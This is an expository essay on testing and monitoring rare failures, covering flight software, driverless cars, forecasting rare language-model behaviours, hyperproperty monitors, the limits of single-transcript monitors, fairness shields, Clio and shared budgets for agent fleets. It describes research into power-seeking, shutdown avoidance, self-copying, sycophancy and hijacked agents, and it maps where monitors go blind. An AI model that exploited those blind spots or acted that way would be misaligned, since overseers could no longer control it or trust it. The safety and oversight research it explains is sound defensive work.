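Butler and Finelli (1993) described this problem for flight computers in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. A computer with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight would run for 1.14 million years, on average, before it failed. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take about 114 years.

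Fixing bugs during testing doesn't help enough. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from a program whose failure rate fell as engineers removed six bugs. The projected rate reached the target after 23 bugs were removed, but finding the 23rd alone would take 340,000 years of testing.

Butler and Finelli found an exception. If a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected testing time falls to 1.3 years. This didn't help with flight computers, which handle ten or more inputs a second. It is more relevant to chatbots, because a developer can run thousands of conversations at once without waiting for anyone to type. But they also warned that checking an answer often takes longer than producing it, which is still true of many conversations.

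Kalra and Paddock estimated in *Driving to Safety* (2016) that demonstrating the reliability of driverless cars would take hundreds of millions of miles and sometimes hundreds of billions. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* gives one of their benchmarks as 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate is no higher.

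Kalra and Paddock thought existing fleets would need tens or even hundreds of years to drive such distances. Waymo (2026), Alphabet's driverless taxi company, reported 270 million autonomous miles in September 2026. It now adds about 50 million every quarter, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026). At that rate, it can drive another 275 million, the low end of the estimate, in about 16 months. This doesn't refute Kalra and Paddock's main point, that nobody could drive that far before releasing the cars, because Waymo's cars have been carrying passengers.

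Whether the miles count as failure-free depends on the definition of failure. In August 2026, a man in Dallas died after a car hit him and he then hit a Waymo in the opposite lane (CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026)). A definition limited to deaths caused by the driving software might exclude his death. But the benchmark for human drivers includes deaths regardless of fault, so a fair comparison should include it. Counting one death raises the required distance from 275 million to about 435 million miles, and each further death raises it more.

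Less severe crashes are common enough for an ordinary comparison of rates. Waymo estimates that its cars have had 841 fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 82%, which implies that its cars had about 185. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports on an independent study covering roughly 50 million miles, in which Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles and human drivers had 4.06. Evidence of fewer injuries makes a low death rate more plausible, but it doesn't measure that rate.

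Prior evidence can reduce the mileage. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) combines road tests with what an assessor already had reason to believe. According to *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022), an assessor with 90% prior confidence that the cars were a hundred times safer than the target would need only 69 million miles without a death. The assessor would still have to justify that prior confidence.

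### Asking the same question a hundred times

Many safety tests of language models run each prompt only once or a few times. If a model gives a harmful answer to a prompt 5% of the time, three tries have a 14% chance of producing at least one harmful answer, and 100 tries have a 99% chance.

Broadwater tested four models on 90 prompts from 18 categories of risk. With three answers per prompt, the models had average safety scores between 0.77 and 0.99 out of 1. Broadwater then collected 100 answers per prompt at temperature zero, the least random setting. Gemma 3N gave harmful answers 5.4% of the time, and GPT-OSS-20B 1.3% of the time. At those rates, 100,000 such requests would produce about 5,400 harmful answers from Gemma 3N and 1,300 from GPT-OSS-20B.

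The comparison depends on what counts as a failure. If every failure to refuse counts, even when the answer isn't harmful, Gemma fails 11 times as often as GPT-OSS. If gibberish counts too, the ratio falls to 2.5, because GPT-OSS produced gibberish in 6% of its answers.

These tests are good at exposing unreliable models, but they can't establish a rate of 1 in 100 million. Even if all 9,000 answers from a model had been safe and independent, the upper bound on its failure rate would have been 1 in 3,000. Broadwater found that the estimates changed little after 20 to 50 answers per prompt. After that, the main uncertainty is about prompts outside the set of 90, and more answers to the same prompts can't reduce it. The rates also apply only to prompts chosen for their risk, not to a chatbot's whole traffic.

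### Forecasting the most dangerous queries

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, tried to predict failures that a small test is unlikely to contain. They start from a query's elicitation probability, the chance that the model's answer shows a specified bad behaviour. A query that the model refuses every time in a small test may still have an elicitation probability of 1 in 10,000, so measuring this probability gives more information than recording a pass.

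Most of the danger often comes from a few queries with unusually high elicitation probabilities. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only a fraction 1/n of queries reach. Q(1,000), for example, is the threshold for the top 0.1% of queries, and roughly the highest value one would expect among 1,000 queries. A test with 1,000 queries can estimate Q(1,000) but gives no direct evidence about Q(100,000).

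To extrapolate, Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability p into a score,

ψ = −ln(−ln p),

which rises as p rises. They assume that the highest scores behave like the tail of a Gumbel distribution, one of three distributions that the maximum of many random values commonly approaches. In such a tail, the logarithm of the fraction of queries scoring above ψ is close to a straight line:

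ln(1/n) = aψ + b.

They fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test, solve for ψ at a larger n and convert it back into a probability. On this line, every tenfold increase in n adds a constant amount to ψ and so multiplies −ln p by a constant factor.

Suppose Q(100) is one in a million and Q(1,000) is 1 in 10,000. The exponent of ten has gone from 6 to 4, a factor of two-thirds. If that continues, the next exponents are 2.67 and 1.78:

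| Queries, n | Forecast or measured Q(n) |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 |

A developer who tested 1,000 queries and saw only refusals could learn that a set of 100,000 queries would probably include one that the model answers about once in 60 tries.

Jones and colleagues use the forecast for three measures of risk:

- Worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among n queries. The forecast is Q(n).
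- Behaviour frequency is the fraction of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a threshold, such as 50%. To forecast it, they find the n at which Q(n) reaches the threshold and take 1/n.
- Aggregate risk is the probability of at least one bad answer when the model answers each of n queries once. If the elicitation probabilities are p_1 to p_n, it equals 1 − (1 − p_1)(1 − p_2)…(1 − p_n).

Aggregate risk, the probability of at least one failure, can be high even if every query looks safe. If each of 100,000 queries has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a failure, the aggregate risk is 63%. For a very large fleet it is nearly always close to 1, so an operator that accepts ten failures a day would do better to forecast the expected number of failures, which is the sum of every query's probability of causing one.

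### How accurate were the forecasts?

For the misuse tests, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 requests on each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. They mostly measured the probability that the tested model would produce a specific harmful sentence, which they could calculate without sampling thousands of answers. They compared forecasts from small sets of these requests with the results for much larger sets.

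When they forecast the worst-query risk for 90,000 queries from 900, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all combinations of test and deployment size, the figure was 72%. The baseline for comparison fits a normal distribution to all the scores, so typical queries influence it more than extreme ones. The table gives the average error in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means a factor of ten:

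| Misuse forecast | Gumbel-tail method | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Behaviour frequency | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Aggregate risk | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The new method is clearly better, but an average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of 50. If this average and the 72% describe the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by more than a factor of 1,000 on average.

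The method underestimated the worst-query risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the baseline. A 95% upper bound should be too low in at most 5% of cases, so a regulator who requires one shouldn't accept these forecasts instead.

Jones and colleagues also checked whether the method works when many different answers count as harmful. They sampled at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 queries from Claude 3.5 Haiku. The average error in worst-query risk was 0.17 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 1.5. When no tested query produced harmful answers more than half the time but a later one did, the method correctly forecast this in 75% of cases.

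In a second set of experiments, on ordinary use, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 sets of standing instructions like those a company might give an assistant for sales or medicine. They then asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. For single questions, forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by 0.05 on average, versus 0.12 for the baseline. When they combined ten questions into one score, the baseline did about as well. Answers to invented multiple-choice questions may also differ from what a model does when it can act freely.

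### What the forecasts assume

The method assumes that test queries come from the same distribution as queries in deployment. Jones and colleagues suggest drawing test queries from past conversations or a small trial release, but users may take up new tasks when a more capable model arrives.

Failure rates are harder to estimate when users adapt. Suppose one query in ten million contains a trick that works half the time. In a fleet that handles a billion queries a day, the expected number of failures from the trick is 50 a day. If someone publishes the trick and 10,000 people try it the next day, that number rises to about 5,000, even though no query's elicitation probability has changed. Jones and colleagues did not study attackers who learn from earlier attempts.

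The longest extrapolations in the experiments covered about three orders of magnitude. At that range, a developer would need a million test queries to forecast a day with a billion queries. Starting with 1,000 would mean extrapolating over six orders of magnitude. Jones and colleagues expect the method to extend to larger deployments because the line on a logarithmic plot only has to be slightly longer. That is plausible, but a line can fit ten points well even if the trend changes beyond them.

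The Gumbel assumption also implies that the worst query's elicitation probability approaches 1 as the number of queries grows. This may be reasonable for a model that someone can persuade to produce harmful output, but it would make the forecast far too pessimistic for a system with a filter that removes such output every time.

### Starting with a small fleet

Evidence can also come from early operation, as in aviation. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) notes that flight tests might provide about 1,000 flights before certification, while the Airbus A320 series had already made over 62 million. The tests can't support confidence in that many flights, but they can support confidence in the few aircraft that will fly in the first six months. If those aircraft have no accidents, their record supports confidence in a larger fleet for the next six months.

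Bishop and colleagues work out how much confidence each stage can support. Let P be the assessor's prior confidence that the system has no dangerous fault at all. Suppose it has completed T runs without an accident and the operator plans another kT. If x is the probability that a faulty system would have survived the first T runs, the probability that the next kT are also free of accidents is

(P + (1 − P)x^(k+1)) / (P + (1 − P)x).

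Nobody knows x, so the method uses the value that makes the result lowest. A very bad system would probably have failed already, and a nearly perfect one would probably survive the next stage too, so the worst case lies between them. With P = 92% and k = 5, the result is about 95%, so the operator can be that confident that the system will survive five times as many further runs as it has completed.

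A growing fleet uses up this allowance faster. In one of their examples, five vehicles operate for 24 months without an accident, or 120 vehicle-months. That supports confidence in another 600 vehicle-months, which is ten years for the same five vehicles. If the operator starts adding ten vehicles a month, the 600 vehicle-months last about 10 months. If it adds three a month for the first year and ten a month after that, the period of confidence never falls below 15 months.

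The same arithmetic applies to a chatbot if the prior confidence is justified. A month with a million conversations a day and no catastrophe gives the developer 30 million safe conversations, which is enough evidence to support another 150 million. The developer would reach that number in 150 days at the same traffic, but in less than four hours at a billion conversations a day.

Much of this confidence comes from the prior, P. A prior of 82% is enough for 95% confidence in as many future runs as the system has already completed, but for a hundred times as many, the prior has to be almost 95%, so the past runs add very little. Bishop and colleagues think a high prior could be justified for simple safety systems in a mine or factory, but not for a consumer car on public roads. It would be even harder to justify for a language model, though perhaps not for a simple program that blocks payments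 above a fixed amount.

They also describe a weaker version, in which the assessor is confident only that the failure rate is very low. This version works for short periods, but even a very low rate matters once the operator plans enough runs. In either version, a single accident destroys the assessor's confidence, so the method is better suited to catastrophes than to a budget that permits ten failures a day.

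Updates cause another difficulty, because the calculation assumes that neither the system nor its use changes. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) shows how a driverless car's record in one environment can count towards another if there is reason to think the new one is no more dangerous. In its example, 200 scenarios without a failure in the new environment give 84% confidence that the car meets a safety target. Adding 1,000 from the old environment raises that confidence to 90%, and further old evidence adds almost nothing. A developer who replaces a model every few months should expect a similar limit on what the old model's record can prove.

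A later paper gives a reason to start small even when the safety case looks excellent. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, consider an assessor who is 99% sure that a system fails at most once in a billion uses. If the safety argument contains a mistake, the rate could be as high as 1 in 1,000. The expected failure rate could then be

0.99 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.01 × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁵,

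which is 10,000 times the claimed rate. Nearly all of it comes from the 1% chance of a mistake, so proving an even lower rate by the same argument would hardly help.

For the fleet with a billion daily episodes, suppose the developer sees a 99% chance that the failure rate is at most 1 in 100 million, and a 1% chance that it is higher but no more than 1 in 10,000. The expected number of failures could then be about 1,000 a day, a hundred times the budget. A small release limits the damage if the developer is wrong, and a record without failures makes the highest rates less likely.

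### Harm that passes every test

All of these methods depend on judging whether each individual episode failed. This is possible for a crash or a harmful answer, but if no single episode shows the harm, every test passes and the calculated failure rate is close to zero.

Suppose an episode fails if it costs somebody more than one cent. After 300 million tests without a failure, the operator can be 95% confident that at most about ten of its billion daily episodes fail. The rest could still cost one cent each, or $10 million a day in total. Running ten times as many tests would lower the limit from ten failures a day to one but leave the $10 million unchanged. Likewise, no number of tests on single story ideas would have revealed the loss of diversity that Doshi and Hauser found.

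A tester can sometimes solve this by treating a group of episodes as one trial. In recruitment, a trial could be one qualified person applying to 20 employers, and it would count as a failure if all 20 rejected that person. If 300 randomly chosen qualified people each receive at least one interview, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 1% on the share rejected everywhere. But the tester needs results from all 20 employers and must know in advance which decisions belong together. If any two episodes might combine to cause harm, a billion episodes contain about 5 × 10^17 pairs.

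When a limit applies to the fleet's total harm per day, each day is one trial. A year in which the total never exceeds the budget provides 365 trials, even if the fleet ran 365 billion episodes. If the days are independent, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 0.8% on the chance of exceeding the budget on a given day, or about one such day every four months. Counting each episode as a trial would give a far lower bound, but it would ignore failures with a common cause. The operator also has to measure the total each day, because it can exceed the budget without anyone complaining.

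## Can harm spread across runs be detected while the system operates?

An operator needs a monitor to keep a fleet's daily harm within a budget. A monitor is a program that observes the system in use and reports when a requirement fails. A monitor for total harm can be very simple. It adds each episode's harm to a running sum and raises an alarm when the sum exceeds the budget, so it can discard each conversation after scoring it. Checking a requirement that compares episodes can take far more memory, and some requirements cannot be checked by observation alone.

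### How much a monitor has to remember

Finkbeiner distinguishes two ways of monitoring hyperproperties. A parallel monitor follows a known number of traces side by side, one step at a time, which suits a test that runs several copies of a program on different secret inputs. A sequential monitor receives traces one after another, and their number isn't known in advance. A chatbot's traffic is closer to the second case, since a monitor can treat each conversation as a trace that arrives when the conversation ends.

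The basic sequential algorithm stores every trace seen so far. For each combination of traces, it also stores how close that combination has come to a violation. If the requirement compares two traces, a thousand conversations give a million ordered pairs, and a million conversations give a trillion.

*Monitoring Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner, Hahn and colleagues, 2018) explains that some requirements need much less memory to monitor. If a chatbot must give everyone the same answer about a voting deadline, the monitor can store the first answer and compare all later ones with it. But if a recruiting model must treat candidates with the same qualifications alike, the monitor has to store a decision for every set of qualifications it has seen, and no algorithm can avoid this. In other cases, the monitor can discard a trace because another one places stricter demands on future runs.

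Proving a violation takes more memory than detecting it. An operator can detect that losses have exceeded the budget by storing a single number, but an auditor who wants proof needs the traces themselves.

### What no finite number of runs can settle

A monitor checking a requirement on all combinations of runs can report "violated" or "not violated yet", but never "satisfied", because the next run may break the requirement. The only exception is a requirement that nothing could violate. If the requirement is that some combination of runs exists, the monitor can confirm it but never refute it.

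Requirements that mix "for all" and "there exists" are usually harder to monitor. For example, a rule might require that every applicant rejected by one employer get an interview from another. If Ana has 19 rejections, the monitor can't report a violation, because her 20th application may still lead to an interview. It also can't confirm that the rule holds, even if everyone so far has had an interview, because the next applicant may get none.

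A limit on the number of runs removes this difficulty. If the rule covers each person's first 20 applications, the monitor can decide Ana's case after the 20th. Finkbeiner, Hahn and colleagues show that a monitor can settle mixed requirements by the time it reaches such a limit. A budget for a stated period works the same way, because the operator can confirm compliance once the period ends.

### Constructing the missing runs

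In *Monitoring Hyperproperties over Observed and Constructed Traces*, Chalupa, Henzinger and Oliveira da Costa (2025) let the monitor produce runs itself instead of waiting for them. The specification includes a generator, a function that takes an observed trace and returns others to compare with it. The generator might run the program again with a different secret input, or search the program's code for a run with certain features.

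A verdict that a required run doesn't exist is sound only if the generator covers every run the system could produce, at least in the features that matter. Otherwise, the generator may have left out the required run. A verdict that the run does exist is sound only if the generator never returns a run the system couldn't produce.

In one experiment, a simulated robot crossed a ten-by-ten grid towards a secret target while an observer saw only which areas it passed through. Two journeys with the same public instructions but different visible routes would show that the robot was leaking information about its target. A monitor that only watched sometimes needed hundreds of journeys to find such a pair, and stopped after 2,048 if it had found none. It never found a pair when the instructions listed more than nine areas. With a generator that sampled other journeys with the same instructions, the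 monitor typically detected the leak after observing one or two journeys.

Generators can also prevent false alarms. In tests on 30 small programs, the watching monitor reported several violations only because the required run was missing from its 200 observations. A search of the code then found that run. This search was sometimes slower than watching, and it needs access to the program. Nobody can search a large language model's behaviour this way, but an operator can run the model again with one detail changed, as Bone and colleagues did with candidates' names.

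### What one transcript can reveal

*The Oversight Gap* (Xu, 2026) measures how much less a monitor can detect when it sees only one run. In the main example, several customers share an AI system, and a user asks it for a personal detail such as a delivery address. If the system answers with another customer's address, it has leaked private data. The transcript may look the same as one with the correct address, because it doesn't show whose address it is.

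Let P₀ be the probability distribution of transcripts when the system works properly and P₁ the distribution when it leaks. The total variation distance between them, TV, is the largest difference between P₀ and P₁ in the probability of any one set of transcripts. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if no transcript can occur under both.

Balanced accuracy is the average of two rates: the share of leaks that the monitor blocks and the share of proper transcripts that it approves. Guessing gives 50%. If A is the set of transcripts that the monitor approves, its balanced accuracy is

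½[P₀(A) + 1 − P₁(A)] = ½ + ½[P₀(A) − P₁(A)].

The last difference can't exceed TV, so no monitor that sees one transcript can do better than

½ + TV/2.

A monitor reaches this bound if it approves exactly the transcripts that are more likely under P₀. For example, if 30% of leaks show something absurd, such as a blood group in place of an address, and the rest look normal, TV is 0.3 and the best possible score is 65%, however capable the model is.

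Xu tested nine language models, from the small Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, on 40 kinds of personal detail. When TV was 0, all nine scored about 50%, the best possible score. When TV was 1, every leak showed the wrong kind of value. A 20-line program that checked for this scored 100%, while the models averaged 60.9% and the best reached 70%.

The instructions caused much of this gap. When Xu added a sentence asking whether the value was of the right kind, the average for seven of the models rose from 58.9% to 83.8%. All nine models are old by the standards of late 2026. Newer ones may do better without the hint, but the limit at TV = 0 still applies to them.

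To get past that limit, a monitor needs information from outside the transcript. In a second experiment, with TV at 0, Xu varied what the models received and whether they also had an explicit rule for comparing the two values:

| What the monitor has | Without the rule | With the rule |
|---|---|---|
| One transcript | 50.5% | 50.4% |
| A second run with the other customers' data changed | 65.8% | 90.0% |
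| The user's true stored value | 68.2% | 100% |

With one transcript, the rule told the models to imagine the second run. What they imagined matched the real run only 1.2% of the time, mostly because they repeated the value they had already seen. (Only six models took part in the tests with the stored value.)

The method's results vary by model and by what the monitor compares. On sycophancy, where a system agrees with whatever view the user has expressed, a second run and a rule gave an average of 83.9%, but individual models ranged from 50% to 100%. When the monitor compared only the detail the user had asked for, it caught 99.7% of leaks in that detail but only 1.4% of leaks elsewhere in the answer. When it compared everything in the answer, it caught 90.4% of the leaks elsewhere but also flagged 75.7% of proper answers.

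Xu's experiments use mostly artificial conversations. An earlier version of the benchmark had a serious flaw, though two language models had approved it. In 25 of 28 comparable pairs, the leaked value was the larger or later one, so a monitor could guess it from size alone. Xu withdrew three findings and rebuilt the test to assign the values at random, which makes the result at TV = 0 much more trustworthy.

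### Random answers and large totals

If a system always gives the same output for the same input, two runs are enough to prove that a change in the input mattered. A language model's answers usually vary even when the input stays the same. If either version of the input can produce every answer, no finite number of runs proves a difference, and the monitor has to compare how often each answer appears under each version.

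Let ε now be the difference to be detected, measured as a total variation distance. For a yes-or-no answer, this is the difference between the two probabilities of "yes". If the true probability is near 50%, the frequency of "yes" in k runs is typically off by about 1/(2√k). This error has to be small compared with ε, so k has to grow in proportion to 1/ε². Detecting a difference of 10 percentage points takes on the order of 100 runs of each version, 1 point takes about 10,000, and 0.1 points takes about a million. An operator can therefore replay a sample of conversations this many times, but hardly all of them.

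Xu's tests compare pairs of runs, so they can show that an answer depended on something it shouldn't have, but not how much harm the rest of the fleet has done. The bound still limits what a monitor can learn about totals. Suppose two fleets have the same kinds of conversation in the same proportions, but one has a thousand times as many. Their transcripts have the same distribution, so the total variation distance (TV) is 0, and a monitor that reads one transcript can only guess which fleet has exceeded its harm budget.

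### Monitoring fairness between groups

Run-time monitoring is most developed for group fairness. One common measure, demographic parity, is the difference between two groups' acceptance rates. A bank that approves 60% of loan applications from group A and 52% from group B has a gap of 8 percentage points, which can't be seen in any single decision.

*Monitoring of Static Fairness* (Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues, 2025) presents monitors that observe a system's decisions without access to the model behind them. After each decision, the monitor gives a range for the system's bias and a confidence level for that range. Each update took less than a millisecond.

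The estimator can be tiny. Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness*, describe one that stores only the average so far, R, and the number of decisions, t. If x is 1 for an approval and 0 for a rejection, the update is

R_t = (x_t + (t − 1)R_{t−1})/t.

After 60 approvals in 100 applications, the approval rate R is 0.6. One more approval raises R to (1 + 100 × 0.6)/101 ≈ 0.604. The monitor can keep one such average for each group and calculate the exact gap between groups in the decisions so far, whatever process produced those decisions.

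It needs a confidence bound to say anything about the underlying approval rate. If that rate is constant and δ is the permitted chance of error, the true rate lies within

√(ln(2/δ)/(2t))

of R with probability at least 1 − δ. This guarantee holds at any one moment chosen in advance. Someone who checks after every decision will almost certainly see a wrong range eventually. Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner therefore also give a wider bound, which has a 1 − δ chance of being right at all times. For δ = 5%, their formulas give these margins in percentage points:

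| Decisions | Right at one chosen time | Right at all times |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±13.6 | ±28.2 |
| 1,000 | ±4.3 | ±9.4 |
| 10,000 | ±1.4 | ±3.1 |
| 100,000 | ±0.4 | ±1.0 |

A monitor that can raise an alarm at any time has to use the last column. After 1,000 decisions for each group, the bank's gap of 8 points could reflect an underlying gap anywhere from −11 to +27 points. After 10,000 for each group, or 20,000 people in total, the range is about 2 to 14 points, which excludes zero, so the monitor can report a bias. With a 5% chance of error for each group, the chance that either range is ever wrong is at most 10%.

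These margins are wrong if the approval rate changes. Suppose a system approves 90% of applications for a long time, then 10% for equally long, and keeps alternating. Its long-run rate is 50%, but during the first period a monitor that assumes a constant rate would report a rate near 90% with a narrow margin. Bounds for changing systems need further assumptions, such as a limit on how long the system takes to settle into its typical behaviour. Without any assumption, the long-run average cannot be estimated, because a system that has rejected everyone so far might approve everyone from tomorrow. A developer who updates a model every few weeks should be cautious about pooling decisions from different versions.

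### Fairness shields

A shield goes further than a monitor because it can change a decision before it takes effect. *Fairness Shields* (Cano, Henzinger and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a company hiring a customer service team in a country with two languages. The number of speakers of one language may differ from the number of speakers of the other by at most 10% of the team's size. If the team has 100 places and each person speaks one language, neither language can have more than 55 speakers. Once the team has 55 speakers of one language, the shield has to overrule any recommendation to hire another speaker of that language.

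Before that point, the shield can either overrule a recommendation now, for a known penalty, or wait and risk having to overrule more later. It finds the policy with the lowest expected penalty by working backwards from the last decision. A final outcome within the limit adds no penalty, while one outside it adds an infinite penalty. At each earlier step, the shield picks the option with the lower expected penalty. For demographic parity, it only has to count the applicants and acceptances in each group. An error in the forecast of future applicants increases the penalty, but the limit still holds.

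In tests on standard datasets, such as credit and criminal records, unshielded models broke the limit on demographic parity in 44% of cases. They broke the limit on equal opportunity, which compares acceptance rates only among people who deserve acceptance, in 65% of cases. With a shield, no model broke either limit at the end of the fixed period. Shields lowered average accuracy by less than 9 percentage points for demographic parity, but by more than 50 points in some equal opportunity tests. A shield can also treat similar people differently, because someone who applies late in the period may lose a place that an earlier applicant would have got.

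Fairness in each period doesn't guarantee fairness overall. Suppose a system rejects all 100 applicants in the first period, 1 from group A and 99 from group B, then accepts all 100 in the second, 99 from A and 1 from B. The groups' acceptance rates are equal within each period, but over both periods the system accepts 99% of group A and 1% of group B. An operator that reports each month or each deployment separately could miss the same kind of gap.

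One remedy is for the shield to take all earlier decisions into account at the start of each period. In the experiments, shields that did this stayed within the limit in every run. Another is to keep each group's acceptance rate within the same fixed range, say 40% to 50%, in every period. The overall rates then stay in that range too, so the gap between them can't exceed 10 points. This second method is stricter than necessary and fails when a period has too few applicants from one group.

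### Reading usage in aggregate

A shield acts on decisions that someone has already defined and labelled, but a chatbot's developer often doesn't know in advance what to count. *Clio* (2024), by Tamkin, McCain and colleagues at Anthropic, describes a way to look for unexpected patterns. A language model summarises each conversation and leaves out identifying details. The system then groups similar summaries, and a model writes a title and description for each group. Clio discards groups that come from too few accounts, and another model checks the remaining descriptions for private information. Analysts see the groups and their sizes but not the conversations. On nearly 20,000 artificial conversations with known topics, Clio recovered the mix of topics with 94% accuracy.

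In 2024, Clio revealed a network of automated accounts that used similar prompts to produce spam for search engines. The coordinated activity broke Anthropic's rules, although no individual conversation did.

The minimum group size protects privacy but hides rare harm. Suppose the minimum is 25 accounts and a harmful pattern occurs in one conversation in 10,000. A sample of 100,000 conversations would contain about ten examples, and Clio would discard the group. A sample of a million would contain about 100, enough for Clio to keep the group if it clusters them together.

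Later work has extended the method in two ways. Severity ratings like those of Sharma and colleagues let an operator measure how often conversations reach each level of severity, as well as see their topics. Clio relies on models to follow instructions about private details, whereas *Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) provides differential privacy by adding random noise when it forms groups and selects keywords. A stronger privacy guarantee requires more noise, which affects small groups most and so makes rare harm harder to find.

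### Linking episodes and protecting privacy

The total an operator wants to limit determines how much it has to know about its users. It can sum harm over all conversations without knowing who took part. To cap harm per person, or to find a user whose beliefs shift slightly in each of fifty conversations, it has to know which user was in each conversation. To find applicants whom every employer rejects, someone has to link records across companies.

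An operator's ability to detect harm spread across conversations depends partly on how it samples them. If it keeps a random 1% of conversations, a user with fifty conversations contributes half a conversation on average, and the chance that the sample contains at least two of them is about 9%. If it instead picks 1% of users and keeps all their conversations, it stores about as much data and can follow each of those users over time, but they lose far more privacy than anyone in the first sample.

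An operator can reduce the loss of privacy by storing a running score for each account and deleting the text. The scores are still sensitive, since a list of accounts with signs of delusion is close to a medical record. The operator can protect them further by showing analysts only the number of accounts above a threshold, with random noise added, though noise of about 100 would make a count of 80 useless. The count may be enough to justify changing the model, but it doesn't identify anyone who needs help. Anthropic handles this conflict by using Clio's privacy protections for general research but keeping some results linked to accounts in safety investigations, so that staff can act on them.

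Linking records across companies is harder to justify. A shared identifier would let a regulator count the people whom twenty employers had all rejected, but it would also create a record of everywhere each person had applied. Cryptographic methods can compute such a count without revealing any company's list to the others. The companies would still have to agree on how to recognise the same person in different lists, and on who may act on the result.

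## Can a shared budget block harm before it is done?

A monitor that adds up losses can detect that a company's fifty purchasing agents have exceeded their $250,000 budget, but by then the suppliers have the orders. To keep the total within the budget, software has to check each order before it goes out. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler propose such a check, which they call an irreversibility budget. It adds up the possible losses from payments, deletions and other actions that are hard to undo, and blocks any action that would take the sum over a limit, just as the simplest privacy filter refuses any question that would take its own running sum over a limit.

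### What an action costs

For each order, the software charges the budget for the loss that would remain after any cancellation, compensation and recovery, which is often less than the full price. Nobody knows this loss in advance, so the software uses its 95% value-at-risk, the amount that the loss has a 95% chance of not exceeding.

Let v be the price of an order and r the fraction that the company recovers. The remaining loss is v(1 − r). In the simulation by Mohammadi and Bindschaedler, r varies at random around an average of 0.75, and the remaining loss stays below 52% of the price in 95% of cases. The charge is therefore

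c = 0.52v.

A $15,000 order has a charge of $7,800, although its expected loss is only $3,750.

Different kinds of action need different charges, since a signed long-term contract is much harder to undo than a draft order. In a simulation that mixed refundable and final actions, charging by type let agents carry out 1.8 times as much value as capping face value did. The ratio fell to 1.2 as the types became more alike. An agent can't set its own charge, because a hijacked agent might describe a final transfer as refundable. A trusted registry identifies each action from the tool and the request the agent sends. If several types could match, the software applies the largest charge.

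Value-at-risk does not count losses beyond its threshold, so an action with a small chance of a huge loss can have a charge of zero. The budget would then allow any number of such actions. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler chose value-at-risk because operators know it and it is easy to simulate, and they say the budget could use another measure, such as expected shortfall.

### Reserve, confirm or cancel

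Every action counts against three ledgers. One belongs to the agent, one to the workflow the agent is part of, and one to the tenant, the company or customer that owns the fleet. Each ledger has its own budget B and records the charges reserved for actions in progress and those committed for completed actions. Before an agent acts, the software does the following:

1. It gets the charge c from a trusted pricing service.
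2. It checks in all three ledgers that reserved charges, committed charges and c together are at most B.
3. If any ledger would go over its budget, it refuses the action.
4. Otherwise, it reserves c in all three ledgers and lets the agent proceed.

When the action goes through, the software confirms the reservation, and c moves from reserved to committed. If the agent abandons the action, the software cancels the reservation and c becomes available again.

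Suppose the company's ledger stands at $244,000 out of $250,000. A $15,000 order with a charge of $7,800 would bring it to $251,800, so the software refuses the order, even if the agent placing it has bought nothing all day. A $10,000 order can go ahead because its charge is only $5,200.

The check and the reservation have to be a single operation, or two agents could both claim the last of the budget. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) demonstrated this with live calls to a language model. Three agents shared a budget of 60 units, each worth a thousandth of a cent, and each call cost 23. When the software checked the balance without reserving anything, all three agents passed the check before any of them had recorded its spending, and together they spent 69 units in each of the 30 trials. When the software locked the balance and reserved an estimated 31 units per call, it served one agent, refused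 the other two and stayed within the budget every time. The trials were nearly identical, so they show that the error can happen but not how often it does. Khan also collected 110 public reports of budget problems in agent software. Of these, 63 were confirmed overruns and 11 involved this kind of delegation.

Sometimes it is unclear whether an action went through, for example because the connection failed. In that case, *Agent libOS* (2026), a system that runs AI agents under resource limits, counts the full reserved amount as used unless it has a better measurement. This is cautious because correcting the accounts later can't undo a payment.

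### Fifty agents and one price alert

The main simulation has fifty agents and 1,000 time steps. Each agent has a 0.05% chance of proposing a purchase at each ordinary step. A price alert raises this to 5% for 50 steps, so the expected number of proposals is about 125 during the alert and 24 in the rest of the run. The median purchase is about $15,000. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler ran each condition 300 times and counted a run as overdrawn if unapproved losses exceeded $250,000 after recovery.

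With only a $50,000 cap per order and a rate limit per agent, the software approved every purchase, and all 300 runs were overdrawn. With the shared budget, none were. The table gives average losses as a multiple of the $250,000 limit:

| Agents | Local limits only | Shared budget |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | below 1 | about 0.48 |
| 50 | 2.4 | about 0.48 |
| 200 | 9.7 | about 0.48 |
| 1,000 | 48 | about 0.48 |

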